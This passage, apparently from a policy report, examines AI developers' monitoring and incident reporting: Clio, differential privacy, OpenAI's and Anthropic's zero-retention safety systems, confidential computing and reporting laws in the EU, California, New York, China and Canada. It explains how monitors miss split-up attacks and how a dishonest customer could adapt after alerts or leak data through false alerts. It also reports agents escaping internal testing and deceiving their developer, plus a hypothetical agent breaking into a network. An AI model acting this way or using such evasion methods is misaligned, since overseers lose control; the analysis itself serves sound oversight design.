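It is also unclear whether the therapist's rule would have required a call in June 2025. The California statute requires an identifiable victim, and there may not have been one, because the reported target was a famous mall. Lawmakers who want companies to report cases like Van Rootselaar's would need a broader duty than California imposes on therapists. The Tarasoff case also shows that a report to the police is not always enough.

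### Whether the law should require a report

The argument for a legal duty starts from OpenAI's position in June 2025. It wrote the threshold, applied it in private and bore none of the physical risk. Such a company has reasons to keep quiet, since a referral takes staff time, upsets customers and draws attention to its product's responses. Voluntary rules can also vary between companies and change without notice. A law could set one threshold for every company and make someone outside the company responsible for checking the results. Eby wants a national standard and said in March that OpenAI would help the province argue for one.

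Opponents reply that a legal duty would create a new bias, towards reporting too much. If companies face penalties for staying silent but none for a needless report, their lawyers will advise them to report anything doubtful. The police might then receive so many reports that they miss the serious ones. Parliament could reduce this danger by protecting companies that reasonably decide not to report, and by requiring a trained person to review each case before the company reports it.

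Leyton-Brown expects OpenAI's tighter rules to wrongly flag more users even without a law. He points to automatic reports of child abuse images, which have wrongly implicated parents who photographed a child in the bath, and to no-fly lists, from which innocent people have struggled to remove their names. These examples are persuasive because both systems acted on a resemblance and the people affected found the mistake hard to correct.

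Supporters of a duty to report can answer that a human reviewer should catch many such mistakes, and that a report is not a conviction. A police officer can speak to the novelist, see his manuscript and leave. But the visit is harmless only if officers behave well and do not keep his name on file indefinitely. A fair reporting law would therefore need rules for the police as well as the companies, including when the police must delete a report that led to no further action.

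Lawmakers would also have to decide whether companies must look for threats or only report those they find. A duty to look would mean scanning everyone's conversations. Requiring companies to report only the threats they already know about would be less intrusive, but it would give them a reason to avoid finding more.

### Canada's bill

Canada's federal government introduced *Bill C-34* in the House of Commons on 10 June 2026. The bill would regulate large social media and chatbot services and create a Digital Safety Commission to supervise them. It contains no general duty to report threats to the police.

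Instead, section 17 would require the Commission to issue guidelines on when companies "should" notify the RCMP about content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that one person will kill or seriously injure another. This threshold is much lower than OpenAI's old one, because the risk need not be imminent and a company needs grounds only to suspect it, not to believe that an attack will happen. Van Rootselaar's messages could well have met it, but so could those of many people who would never hurt anyone, so a great deal depends on how the Commission writes the guidelines. The bill requires it to take account of privacy, equality and freedom of expression.

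Under Section 12, companies need not search proactively for harmful content, although regulations may require technology to block uploads of child sexual abuse material. Section 51 would require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation at once if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure themselves or anyone else, and to direct them to a crisis service where they can reach a person. This could help someone in distress without involving the police, though a person set on an attack could ignore the referral.

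The bill would require more disclosure from social media companies. They would have to tell the Commission what criteria they use for police referrals and how many they make, but their public reports would leave out the circumstances. When a social media company tells a user what it has done about flagged content, it may not mention a report to the police. This protects investigations, but someone the company reported by mistake may not find out from the company.

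Companies that break the act would face penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and criminal fines of up to $20 million or 5% for the worst offences, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* (Epoch Times, also on the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms' website) argues that unclear obligations and such heavy penalties would push chatbot companies to do more than the law requires and make them intermediaries between users and the police. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association worries that platforms would suppress lawful speech to avoid fines.

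The wording of section 17 partly addresses the concern about police reports, since guidelines on what companies should do are not binding. But a company might treat them as binding, because a plaintiff could cite any departure from them as evidence of negligence.

British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill in June but said it fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). After the *Mother Jones* report, she also asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

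The bill passed its second reading on 29 October and went to the House of Commons heritage committee, according to Rebel News' *Liberal online safety bill puts new regulator at centre of free speech*. CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026) describes a November hearing where much of the debate was about the proposed ban on social media accounts for children under 16. In early December the culture minister, Marc Miller, said he was open to "reasonable" amendments, according to Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says*. The bill still has to pass its remaining stages in the House and then the Senate. The new Commission would then have to write its guidelines, so for now each company decides for itself when to call the RCMP about a user who may be planning an attack.

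## Monitoring without staff reading what users write

OpenAI's employees had to read what Jesse Van Rootselaar had written before the company could decide whether to call the police about her. Many monitoring questions don't require this. Software can count how many people ask a model for tax advice, for example. Finding one attacker who spreads his work over many requests is much harder to do without employees reading them, and OpenAI and Anthropic only began offering systems for this in the autumn of 2026.

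### How Clio turns chats into topics

Aggregate analysis studies patterns across many conversations and reports on groups and trends, not individuals. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic described the company's tool for this in *Clio* (2024). Suppose a nurse asks Claude to help her dispute a parking fine she got outside the hospital where she works. Clio processes her chat in five steps.

1. Claude reads the chat and extracts features, such as its language, its length and what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details, so the description might be "dispute a parking fine".
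2. Another program converts each description into an embedding, the kind of number list that Brown and colleagues' monitor uses, and groups descriptions with similar embeddings.
3. Claude reads a sample of the descriptions in each group and writes a title and summary, again without private details. It also arranges the groups under broader headings.
4. Clio drops any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations. If only the nurse and two other people had disputed parking fines, analysts would never see that group.
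5. Claude checks the remaining titles and summaries for private details, and Clio removes any group that fails.

To test Clio's accuracy, the researchers generated thousands of artificial chats on topics they had chosen. Clio recovered the topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. They also had Claude grade the text for private details at successive stages, and it found almost none in the final groups. However, Claude had also written the summaries it was grading, so it may well have missed any private details that it failed to recognise when writing them.

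Anthropic ran Clio on a million chats from its Free and Pro plans. The largest category was building web and mobile apps, at just over 10% of the chats. Staff also compared Clio's groups with the flags from Anthropic's classifiers and found that the classifiers too often flagged job seekers who had uploaded their own CVs and players working out combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons.

In September 2024, Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. Although no single chat broke the rules, the overall pattern did, and Anthropic removed the accounts. To do this, it had to trace the pattern to particular accounts, which went beyond aggregate analysis.

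Anthropic has since used Clio mainly for research. The Anthropic Economic Index, which began in February 2025, matches chats to a US government list of job tasks. A study in June 2025 found that people sought emotional support, advice or companionship in 2.9% of chats. Stein and colleagues want governments to have aggregate figures like these.

Clio's privacy protection can fail when a reader already knows about most of the people in a group, and better instructions to Claude would not fix this. Suppose a group must contain at least 100 accounts to appear in a report, and a local doctor knows that 99 people in her district have asked about a rare illness. If the group appears, she learns that at least one more person has asked.

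### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy deals with the doctor's case by making the published results slightly random. A method *M* is differentially private if:

P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε · P[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

*D* is a collection of data, and *D*′ is the same collection with one person's data removed or replaced. *M*(*D*) is the result the method produces from *D*. *S* is any set of possible results, such as all the reports that mention the rare illness, and P is the probability that the result falls in that set. *e* is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) sets how much the two probabilities may differ. The inequality must hold for every such pair, including when *D* and *D*′ are swapped.

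If ε is 0.1, *e*^ε is about 1.11, so including one patient's chat can make any result at most 11% more likely. The doctor learns very little about that patient from the report, even if she knows everything about the other 99.

A company can meet this definition by adding random noise to its counts. If each person can change a count by at most one and ε is 0.1, the usual method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 14. When 20,000 people ask for tax advice, an error of 14 is less than 0.1% of the total. But when one person asks how to make a nerve agent, the noise hides the difference between one and zero.

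More computing power or a better classifier can't get around this, because the method is meant to hide individuals. Suppose a monitor would wrongly flag a harmless user 0.1% of the time. If an attacker takes that user's place, the inequality also limits how often the monitor can flag the attacker.

| ε | *e*^ε | Highest possible recall, with a false positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.11% |
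| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 3 | 20 | 2% |
| 6.8 | about 900 | 90% |

A recall of 90% would need an ε of about 6.8. At that setting, one person's data can make a result 900 times as likely, so the privacy guarantee is weak.

The limit is looser for large groups. If the guarantee protects each account separately, *k* accounts acting together can change a probability by a factor of up to *e*^(*k*ε). With 100 accounts and an ε of 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, so the method could reveal that a large coordinated campaign exists. It couldn't identify the accounts without breaking the guarantee for each of them.

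### Google's attempt to apply it

Google researchers tried to build a version of Clio with this guarantee, described in *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). The system groups chats with a differentially private method and extracts a few keywords from each chat. It adds noise to the keyword counts for each group and keeps only keywords that enough chats share. A language model then summarizes each group from those keywords, without seeing the chats.

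That model is not given the chats, so it cannot reveal more about them than the keywords do. The guarantee therefore holds even if the model does not follow its instructions, which is the main improvement on Clio.

The researchers compared Urania with a simplified version of Clio that had no such guarantee. AI judges often preferred Urania's summaries, perhaps because frequent keywords produce clear, general descriptions. But the summaries covered fewer topics as the researchers strengthened the privacy setting. Rare topics disappear first, so the summaries could miss a new kind of misuse, which is rare when it begins.

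The differential privacy guarantee covers only what the system publishes. The company still has to process the original chats, and the guarantee doesn't limit how long the company keeps them or which employees can open them.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

Finding an individual attacker requires a different kind of protection, which lets software examine one customer's words but keeps the developer's staff from seeing them. When a bank uses one of OpenAI's models under zero data retention (ZDR), for example, OpenAI's older checks examine each exchange separately, so they can miss decomposition, in which an attacker splits a harmful task into requests that look harmless on their own.

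In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced a remedy called Private Safety Processing. It looks for patterns across related exchanges, including attackers repeatedly testing the safeguards and agents carrying on after someone has told them to stop.

In the version for ZDR customers, the records stay in storage the customer controls. The consultancy Convective's article *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You* uses OpenAI's technical guide to explain the process. When a classifier refers an exchange for a closer look, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the bank's own cloud storage. The record expires after 30 days, and the bank must not set its storage to delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index of where each record is, but no copy of it.

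If the automated checks find a risk, OpenAI receives an alert with a category and a severity, such as "cyber, high", but none of the text. The bank receives the full alert.

When an attack is split into parts, each part may look too harmless for the classifier to refer, so whether the system stores it depends on the sampling rule. Suppose, for illustration, that the rule selects 1% of exchanges at random. If an attacker sends five harmless-looking requests in separate conversations, the chance that the system stores at least two of them is about 0.1%, compared with about 60% if he sends 200. The system will therefore probably be better at catching long campaigns than short ones, unless the classifier refers doubtful exchanges very readily. Requests within a single conversation are easier to connect because software usually resends the earlier turns with each new one, so one record may contain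 the whole conversation.

The other version, which OpenAI calls Private Retention, stores the text on OpenAI's machines. OpenAI can impose either Private Retention or Safety Retention on a customer with written notice. Under Private Retention, however, OpenAI keeps the logs encrypted, and its staff may not read them unless the law requires it. Automated systems may review flagged exchanges and a sample of others.

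It is less clear who can decrypt these logs. In August OpenAI said it was developing storage on its own machines with keys that the customer controls, and that its staff would have no copy. Its developer guide in late November described the logs only as encrypted and referred readers to an appendix of its technical white paper. A business that OpenAI moves to this version should get written confirmation of who holds the keys, because a rule against staff reading the logs is weaker protection than staff not having a key.

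Both versions keep OpenAI's exception for suspected child sexual abuse images, because US law requires the company to report such material.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards system keeps the required 30 days of prompts and responses in the customer's own cloud account. According to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), the encrypted records can also include the model's reasoning.

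Metz reports that the cloud company runs Anthropic's software, which performs occasional 15-minute scans of the stored records. The software looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, for signs that someone has stolen a customer's credentials, and for agents that go beyond what the user intended. Anthropic's ordinary classifiers still check each exchange as it happens, because an occasional scan may come too late to stop an attack.

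When the scan finds something, it creates a report called a Safety Case. According to Abdullahi in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, the report includes the type of harm, the status of the case and the ID numbers of the flagged transcripts. The customer's security team reviews those transcripts and reports its conclusion to Anthropic. Anthropic also receives an alert and some metadata, but it cannot open the transcripts.

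According to Exame, the customer's staff cannot directly read the encrypted safety records either, even though the customer holds the keys. They probably have to look up a flagged transcript in the ordinary logs that the customer's own software keeps. A business that keeps no such logs may have little to review.

The protection also has gaps. On Anthropic's own platform, it covers requests sent through the main messaging interface in a workspace that the customer has set up for it. It does not automatically extend to uploaded files, the results of batch processing or sessions of Claude Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs the agent. A bank that moved its chats to such a workspace but ran its agents on Claude Managed Agents would still have data stored with Anthropic.

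### How the systems compare

Both systems were in use by late November, but only for eligible businesses. OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing in phases on 22 September, according to Convective. Anthropic opened its public beta on 23 November for customers who use Claude directly or through Amazon or Google, and plans to add Microsoft's cloud later.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of a group that includes the largest US banks helped Anthropic with the design. Scott DePasquale, the group's chief executive, said they wanted to know who holds the data and the keys, what the automated review can access, and when a person may look. The table covers similar questions for each arrangement.

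| | Private Safety Processing, customer's storage | Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's storage | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | The customer | OpenAI | The customer |
| What they store | Exchanges that a classifier refers, plus a sample | Flagged exchanges, plus a sample | Prompts and responses for 30 days |
| Who holds the keys | The customer can add its own key, and OpenAI's key then cannot decrypt the records alone | Customer-held keys in the August plan; unspecified in the November guide | The customer |
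| Who reads the text | OpenAI's software | OpenAI's software, and staff if the law requires it | Anthropic's software; the customer's team reviews flagged transcripts |
| What reaches the developer's staff | Category and severity of the alert | Category and severity of the alert | An alert and metadata |
| Who judges a flag | OpenAI, with an appeal by the customer | OpenAI, with an appeal by the customer | The customer, which reports to Anthropic |

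Storing everything for 30 days gives Anthropic's software more to search than a sample would, which should help it find attacks whose parts each look harmless on their own. But the customer also has more sensitive text to protect. Neither company has published its system's recall or false positive rate, so outsiders cannot tell how much the fuller record helps.

In August, Sanchit Vir Gogia of the research firm Greyhound described Anthropic's and OpenAI's approaches as opposites. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted to leave the case with the customer and keep only the alert. By November, Anthropic had moved most of the way to OpenAI's position for customers who choose the new system.

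### A false alarm that the developer cannot inspect

Suppose the bank's security team spends a week using the model to test whether anyone could break into the bank's own payment system. The requests look like preparations for a robbery, so the automated check raises an alert.

An OpenAI employee can see that the bank has a serious cyber alert, but not that the target belongs to the bank. She can ask the bank about the alert, restrict the bank's access or wait. *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse*, in The Indian Express, noted in August that OpenAI had given few details of how it would handle false positives, apart from saying that customers could investigate alerts in their own systems and share information if they wanted to appeal.

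An appeal can be awkward for the customer, because the best evidence of its innocence is often the text it wanted to keep private. The bank could probably send a short extract or a signed statement from its head of security. A law firm might be unable to share even an extract if the text came from a client's confidential papers.

Anthropic's arrangement handles this case better because the bank's staff are allowed to see the bank's data and can find out in minutes whether their colleagues had permission to run the test. Anthropic's reviewers could not learn that from the transcript.

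This is worse for everyone else, because it makes the classifier's mistakes harder to correct. A reviewer who reads a false alarm can often see which words misled the classifier. If the bank reports only that 198 of its 200 alerts were false, Anthropic learns that precision there was 1%, but not what caused the mistakes. The same mistakes may then occur at a hundred other banks. Customers could help by sending artificial examples that resemble the false alarms but contain no private information.

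Reviewing alerts also takes time and skill. Gogia told CBINEWS that ZDR moves the work of investigating to the customer without removing it. A large bank already employs people who investigate suspicious activity, but a start-up with 12 employees may simply mark every alert as false.

### A customer who is the attacker

The division of labour works badly if the customer is the one misusing the model. A firm might present itself as a security consultancy but actually break into companies. Under Anthropic's system, the firm would learn from the alert that the monitor had flagged it and which transcripts were responsible. It could use this information to change its methods, and it would report that the work was authorised testing.

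An honest consultancy would give the same answer. If Anthropic thinks there is a 5% chance that a flagged firm is an attacker, and every firm claims to have permission, the claim leaves that chance at 5%. The company needs evidence that attackers would find harder to produce, such as a contract with the owner of the system under test. Suppose 80% of honest firms could supply one quickly, but only 10% of attackers could. The chance that a firm was an attacker would then fall below 1% if it quickly supplied a contract, and rise to about 19% if it didn't. A 19% chance would justify more questions, but about four out of five such firms would still be innocent.

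The developer keeps some power, since it gets its own alert and can close the account without reading the text. It also knows who the customer is and how the customer pays. But it would have to act on the output of software whose mistakes it can't examine, and a wrong decision could cut off a hospital or a bank.

An attacker who controls the storage could also try to delete the records. OpenAI's index should help detect this, because the company's software can check whether a record still exists where the index places it. A record may be missing only because an engineer chose the wrong setting, but the developer can still insist that the customer fix the problem.

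Attackers who use several front companies are harder to detect. If each company has its own storage, a scan cannot compare one company's records with another's. Anthropic identified the campaigns to copy Claude partly because thousands of accounts sent nearly identical prompts. If it received only alerts, it would have to connect the accounts through categories, times and payment details, which are weaker evidence.

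Both companies reduce these dangers by deciding which businesses are eligible. A well-known bank is unlikely to be a front for criminals, but somebody may steal its password, or one of its employees or agents may misuse the model. In those cases the bank has good reason to investigate honestly, and it knows more than the developer does. The systems are therefore much better suited to protecting honest customers from intruders than to catching dishonest customers.

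### Keeping text sealed while a computer uses it

Encrypted storage protects text only until the text is used. To answer a question, a model ordinarily needs the text in readable form in a computer's memory, where someone with enough access to the machine might copy it. Convective points out that OpenAI's ZDR promise is about its "personnel" and still allows its software to process the content.

Confidential computing narrows this gap with special hardware. The processor encrypts the data in a protected area of memory and decrypts it only inside the chip, while working on it. The machine's operating system and administrators cannot read the protected area by normal means.

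The customer also needs to know that its text is going to such an area and which program will receive it. It can find out through remote attestation:

1. The chip calculates a short code from the program in the protected area. Changing the program changes the code.
2. The chip signs the code with a secret key that traces back to its manufacturer.
3. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the code with that of a program the customer has approved.
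4. If both are correct, the customer's software sends its text in a form that only the protected area can decrypt.

OpenAI is applying this to the model itself. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 25 November the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a test of Private Inference with a small group of business customers. Private Inference is meant to hide prompts and responses from OpenAI, even while the model is processing them. The test is an invitation-only early trial (a closed alpha), and OpenAI says it is preparing more computing capacity for a larger release. Apple uses a similar approach when its assistant Siri sends requests to the cloud.

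Private Inference would make the design of the safety checks more important. If OpenAI can't see the text at any point, a monitor that needs the text has to run inside a protected area as well. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team working on this, argues that these technologies can support strong safety checks without routine human access. Tetali's *Improving Safety with Privacy* also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates.

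A customer still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, because a faulty chip could sign a false statement. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment attached to the memory to extract secret keys from protected areas on Intel and AMD processors. The attack required physical access to the machine, which most criminals lack but a dishonest employee in the data centre might have.

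Attestation also identifies a program without showing that it is safe. Somebody has to read the source code, check that it produces the approved program, and look for ways it could send text out. Alerts can also carry information. An alert with a choice of 10 categories and four levels of severity can convey about 5 bits, far too little for a paragraph of text. A dishonest program could still send a secret slowly through thousands of false alerts, so customers would need to limit and log alerts.

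A developer also has a practical reason to keep its monitor's exact rules secret, because attackers could practise against published rules until they found a request that got through. But customers then can't confirm what the monitor looks for, which might include their business plans. An independent auditor could examine the rules in private, but the developer may change its classifiers every few weeks as attackers change their methods. Each change produces a new code, which the auditor would have to approve before customers' software would accept it. During an attack, the developer might have to choose between waiting for that approval and asking customers to accept a program that nobody outside the company has checked.

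## What developers must report to governments and the public

Much of what a developer learns from its logs never leaves the company. A government can rely on private monitoring only if the company has a duty to look for harm and report it, an outsider can check the report, and somebody has the power to act on it. At OpenAI in June 2026, alerts led staff to the misbehaving agents, but staff let the test continue, and outsiders couldn't object because they didn't know about the alerts.

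The laws in force by December 2026 do more to require reports than to let anyone check them.

### The EU's rules for the most capable models

Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. The act specifies no deadline in days for these models. The European Commission (2025) set deadlines in its Code of Practice, which developers can follow voluntarily to show that they comply.

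| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The period starts when the developer knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The developer must send updates at least every four weeks until the case is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

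The Code also requires developers to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users and business customers how to report them. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* (in a copy hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk) lists further methods for monitoring after release, including bug bounties, watching public forums for signs of misuse, and logging that protects privacy. These methods are only examples, and the Code doesn't set a minimum share of problems that monitoring must catch, so a developer could monitor poorly and still claim to follow it.

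Developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, its chains of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. This requirement doesn't apply if the model is no riskier than one already judged safe. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. This access lets evaluators test the model but not read the company's logs, so they might not know if the company left an incident out of its reports.

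The Commission has had the power to act since 2 August 2026. It can request information, demand access to a model or have it recalled, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Office's requests in late August were an early use of these powers. The office's ability to check what it receives depends on its staff. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people, although they expected only about 5 to 15 companies to fall under these rules.

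A company that refuses to sign the Code, as Meta did in 2025, still has to comply with Article 55. It can propose its own way of complying, but without the certainty of agreed deadlines.

### High-risk systems and their postponed dates

The AI Act also regulates AI systems by what they are used for. Its high-risk uses include screening job applications, deciding who gets credit, and controlling some medical devices. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to monitor it after release under a written plan, and Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, gives the deadlines as 15 days in general, 10 days if the system may have caused a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. In 2025 the Commission proposed that in sectors that already have equivalent reporting rules, only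 violations of fundamental rights should need a separate report under Article 73.

The insurer's windscreen assistant would probably fall outside these duties, because the act's insurance category covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. A tool that sifts CVs would be covered. If it marked down applicants with certain names, it could breach discrimination law, which would count as a serious incident. The provider would have to compare many decisions to find the pattern, so without the monitoring that Article 72 requires, it might not discover the incident it has to report under Article 73.

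In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. These rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Articles 72 and 73 are not on the regulation's list of postponed rules. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, a page from a service that tracks technology laws, concludes that both articles took effect on 2 August 2026 for some AI in regulated products. The wording supports this, but the regulation did postpone the rules that define a high-risk system, so a provider could reasonably argue that it has no such system to monitor until they apply. The Commission also has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for the monitoring plan, so lawmakers evidently did not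 expect most companies to have a plan yet.

The same regulation gives the AI Office strong powers over systems built by the company that made the underlying model, which would generally include ChatGPT. Providers of these systems will report high-risk incidents to the AI Office instead of national authorities. The office's officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and bring in independent experts. They can also order a company to keep any data they need for an investigation, which could keep users' chats in storage past their deletion date, as the New York court's order to OpenAI did.

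### California's SB 53

California's law on frontier models, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies mainly to very severe harm. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) lists harm from a catastrophic risk and loss of control of a model, where that loss causes death or injury, as such incidents. The statute also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury,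 the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

The statute supports the Assembly's analysis, which applies the duty to any developer of a frontier model, whereas Davis Wright Tremaine says that it applies to large developers. But only developers with annual revenue above $500 million can face the fine of up to $1 million per violation. The EU's maximum fine for a company with $20 billion in revenue would be $600 million.

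The law does little to make developers look for dangers. Large developers must explain in a published framework "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, as the Assembly's analysis puts it. They also send the state confidential summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. These summaries are useful, since OpenAI's agents escaped during internal testing, but they give the state only the company's own view of the danger.

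Checks on what developers report are also weak. The California Legislature exempted incident reports from public-records requests. CalMatters (2025) reports that state legislators and the governor will receive them, possibly without details that companies call trade secrets. The public has to wait for annual anonymised reports, which must begin by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that it is unclear what will happen after a report is made, and that outside evaluators get no protection from retaliation.

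Whether OpenAI had to report the attack on Hugging Face depends on how the law defines a reportable incident. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. OpenAI might have had to report the agents' deception, but it could argue that the deception did not materially raise catastrophic risk. If OpenAI did file a report, the public may never be able to identify it, because the state's annual report will leave out names.

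### New York and China

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will give large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state after they determine that one has occurred, a shorter deadline than California's. An office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers. This choice is promising because the department already examines banks and insurers and is used to asking companies for their records.

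In China, providers of many public AI services must verify users' real identities, usually through a phone number, and network operators must keep certain logs for at least six months. Under rules in force since August 2023, a provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. If a user is doing something illegal with the service, the provider must act against the user, keep the records and report the activity.

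China requires developers to look for illegal content and report it, and the government has ample power to inspect and punish them. But "illegal content" includes political speech that the government forbids, and no independent outsider checks how officials use the reports.

The table compares the main reporting duties.

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Maximum penalty |
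|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, models with systemic risk (enforceable since August 2026) | A serious incident involving the model | 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office and sometimes national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU, high-risk systems (main rules from December 2027) | A serious incident involving the system | 2 to 15 days | National authority, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | Set by national law, or as above for most companies under the AI Office |
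| California (in force since January 2026) | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Office of Emergency Services, or the police or another authority if danger is imminent | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| New York (from January 2027) | A safety incident | 72 hours | The state | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| China (in force) | Illegal content or illegal use | No fixed number of days | The relevant authorities | Suspension of the service, plus penalties under other laws |

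The EU and US rules mostly cover what models do and the harm that follows. None of them creates a general duty to report a user who might be planning violence. Canada's bill leaves that issue to guidelines.

### How much the authority sees

An authority can receive a summary of an incident, counts of many incidents, or the actual exchanges with the model. California's law, as published on Counsel Stack, a legal database, requires only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short statement in plain language, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. An official couldn't judge from such a report whether the developer had found the real cause.

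Under the EU's Code, developers report more about an incident as time passes. The first report covers the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model, and what the developer has done or thinks the authorities should do. Later reports add an analysis of the root cause, including the model's outputs and the inputs that led to them. These may include users' words, although the developer must remove anything that other EU laws protect before the report goes to the AI Office. Developers must also report patterns in their monitoring data that may be connected to the incident, which can include total numbers of near misses.

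This sequence makes sense for privacy, because officials don't need a transcript to warn other hospitals or power companies about a faulty agent. They may need one later if the developer and the user disagree about whether the user or the model was at fault. Routine counts can help show whether incidents are becoming more common, and most of the data that Stein and colleagues want governments to collect are of this kind.

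A developer can report an incident only from records that someone has kept. The Code says relevant information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of an incident, and asks developers to record it beforehand. They must keep their records of an incident for at least five years. These requirements are hard to reconcile with ZDR, since the developer may have deleted the exchange before anyone complained. The customer might still have a copy, but the Code can't oblige the customer to share it.

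### One incident under two laws

Suppose a company that runs hospitals in Madrid and San Diego uses an agent to tidy up its booking system. The agent runs on a frontier model from a developer in California. The agent needs a password it doesn't have, so it breaks into a supplier's network to find one, and then deletes a week of appointments in both cities. On 1 March 2027 the hospitals tell the developer, which confirms from its logs that the model was responsible.

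If the developer has signed the EU's Code, it has to report the cybersecurity breach to the AI Office by 6 March. If it reports that day, it must send an update by 3 April. If it resolves the problem on 10 April, it must send a final report by 9 June explaining which instructions and outputs led to the break-in. In the meantime, the AI Office can ask questions and demand access to the model.

California's law may not require the developer to report anything, because nobody has been hurt, the damage is far below $1 billion, and the agent did not deceive its developer. The state's emergency officials could first learn about the incident involving the San Diego hospital from news reports.

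Suppose that a heart patient whose appointment disappeared dies on 3 March, and the developer hears about it that day. The Code requires the developer to report the death by 13 March if the model may have contributed to it, even indirectly. California would require a report by 18 March, but only if the incident was a "loss of control" that caused the death. The developer could argue that the agent was still doing the hospitals' work, or that the patient might have died anyway. The Code requires a report before such questions are settled, which is better for early warning but will also produce reports of some deaths that the model had nothing to do with.

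### Promises in developers' own policies

Developers also make monitoring commitments that no government asked for, such as Anthropic's 30-day storage rule and OpenAI's instruction to pause activity when staff can't quickly rule out a severe alert. These commitments can be more specific than the law, but the company can change them, as Anthropic did when it exempted some customers.

California makes some of these promises enforceable. A large developer must publish its safety framework and can be fined for breaking it. The developer may still change the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons, and the law does not penalize it for making weak promises.

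### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside his company. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September. Such evaluators could fill the largest gap in the laws, because they can read internal records and notice incidents that the company has not reported.

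The companies and the evaluators then had to agree on what the evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish key findings without such control. Anthropic replied that its previous evaluators control their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it removes confidential information and lets evaluators disclose when it has made major cuts.

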